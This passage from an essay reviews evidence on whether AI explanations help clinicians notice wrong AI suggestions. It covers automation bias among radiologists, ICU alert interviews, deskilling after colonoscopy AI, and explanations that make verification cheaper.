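In a few studies, explanations did seem to help people question the software. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied people reading radiology reports. Some who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction, evidently because the explanation was unconvincing.

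*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested software that recognises genetic syndromes from faces. After a wrong prediction, users' confidence fell by 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without one. The larger fall is consistent with explanations helping users notice errors, but the uncertainty was large, and both groups had a similar pattern of right and wrong answers.

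Confidence is hard to interpret in studies that add the explanation last. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated gestational age on their own, then with the model's prediction, then with both the prediction and an explanation. Their confidence rose at each stage, but the explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on the model. According to the paper, some clinicians may have been more confident because they were doing the task for the third time.

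### What critical-care clinicians say about conflicting explanations

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care and showed them a prototype that warned up to eight hours ahead that a patient might deteriorate. Two attribution methods each listed three factors behind the same alert. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while none of the factors from the other method did. For another patient, both methods listed that sign but ranked it differently.

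The disagreement did not bother most of the clinicians, as long as the alert was right. One senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because finding out what was wrong was the staff's job. This is a reasonable way to treat an alarm, since it only prompts someone to check the patient. Following a dose recommendation requires more trust, and a senior doctor said, "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use".

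The clinicians preferred explanations that fitted their own view of the patient. This could cause trouble, because an explanation that fits a doctor's mistaken view will also seem good. For example, an explanation that lists fever and cough first will reassure a doctor who already wrongly suspects pneumonia.

Interviews like these can show what clinicians want from a display, when they would ignore it and which words confuse them. Many of these clinicians, for example, wanted trends in vital signs and a short explanation they could skip. But interviews can't show how often clinicians would catch an error, and every alert in this study was correct. People also describe their own behaviour imperfectly. In the eye-tracking study, doctors' ratings of the explanations did not match where they had looked. The researchers recruited interviewees partly through past collaborators, so the group may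 have been unusually interested in such tools.

### How long a check takes

The average step-by-step explanation in Spitzer's trial takes 47 seconds to read at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute. A doctor with a minute to decide would have 13 seconds left to compare the explanation with the scan.

Doctors in experiments usually have much longer. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors an hour for up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with GPT-4 averaged 519 seconds per case, and those with only their usual resources averaged 565. Diagnostic scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it also failed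 to use a good deal of sound advice.

The experiments may therefore show clinicians checking at their best. The experiments also contain far more errors than a good product should. A clinician who has seen 300 correct doses in a row has less reason to check the next one than a volunteer who knows that researchers are watching for mistakes.

On the other hand, doctors may take more care with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't, and found no detectable difference. The researchers read this as evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. That is reassuring about wholesale copying, but the comparison could easily miss a doctor who accepted one wrong suggestion.

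### Can juniors check what they could not work out?

The Australian clinicians thought that junior staff had the most to gain from explanations, but junior staff are also the least able to tell when the advice is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

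| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the software's suggestions were correct, but differed more when the suggestions were wrong. Even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy might not notice how heavily its junior radiologists relied on the software.

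Beginners may also not notice when AI makes them less accurate. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* followed 185 medical students who had not yet started clinical placements. With AI, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but not whether their answers had improved.

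#### Loss of skill

Experience may give clinicians less protection against AI errors if relying on AI weakens their own skills. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot bowel growths during colonoscopy. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to depend on the software, but the study was not randomised, and changes in the patients or the workload could also have contributed.

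The same loss of skill could plausibly happen to a doctor who accepts the software's apixaban doses for five years, although checking an argument is a different skill from spotting a growth. She might forget that the rule requires two criteria, and then the explanation "the patient is over 80" would look complete. A hospital could guard against this by having doctors work out some doses before the software shows its answer, which would also show whether their skill was declining.

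### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Supporters of explanations have a good reply to these disappointing results. In 2023, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that explanations improve decisions only when they help a person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. That year, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a similar idea with mazes and found that people accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the answer easy to check.

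Showing the patient's values beside the label's cutoffs can save a doctor a lot of time. Suppose a system gets one dose in 50 wrong, and a careful doctor always notices the error when she checks. If each check takes a minute, she spends 50 minutes for every error she catches. If the display cuts each check to five seconds, she spends about four minutes per error and is much more likely to keep checking.

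Most of the medical trials tested explanations that didn't make the AI's answer easier to check. A heat map over the lung doesn't show whether the shadow is pneumonia, so Jabbour's clinicians still had to read the X-ray. Spitzer's radiologists had to examine the scan to confirm a step such as "there is a mass in the liver", which is most of the work of making the diagnosis. The list of five diagnoses gave them even more to check, and they followed its wrong first choice most often. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports more generally that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to corroborate.

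The results are therefore consistent with the reply but don't confirm it, because none of these trials tested an explanation that was much easier to check than the task was to do. The apixaban dose would make a good test. Researchers could give doctors 50 invented patients and plant errors in five of the doses. One group would see only the dose, another would see the dose with a paragraph of reasons, and a third would see the dose with each value from the chart, and its date, beside the label's cutoff. The doctors would work at their normal speed, and the researchers would measure how many errors each group caught and how long it took.

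A good result would not apply to omissions, such as the blood clot missing from the breathless man's list. To notice one, his doctor has to draw up her own list of possible causes, so checking the answer means doing the task again.
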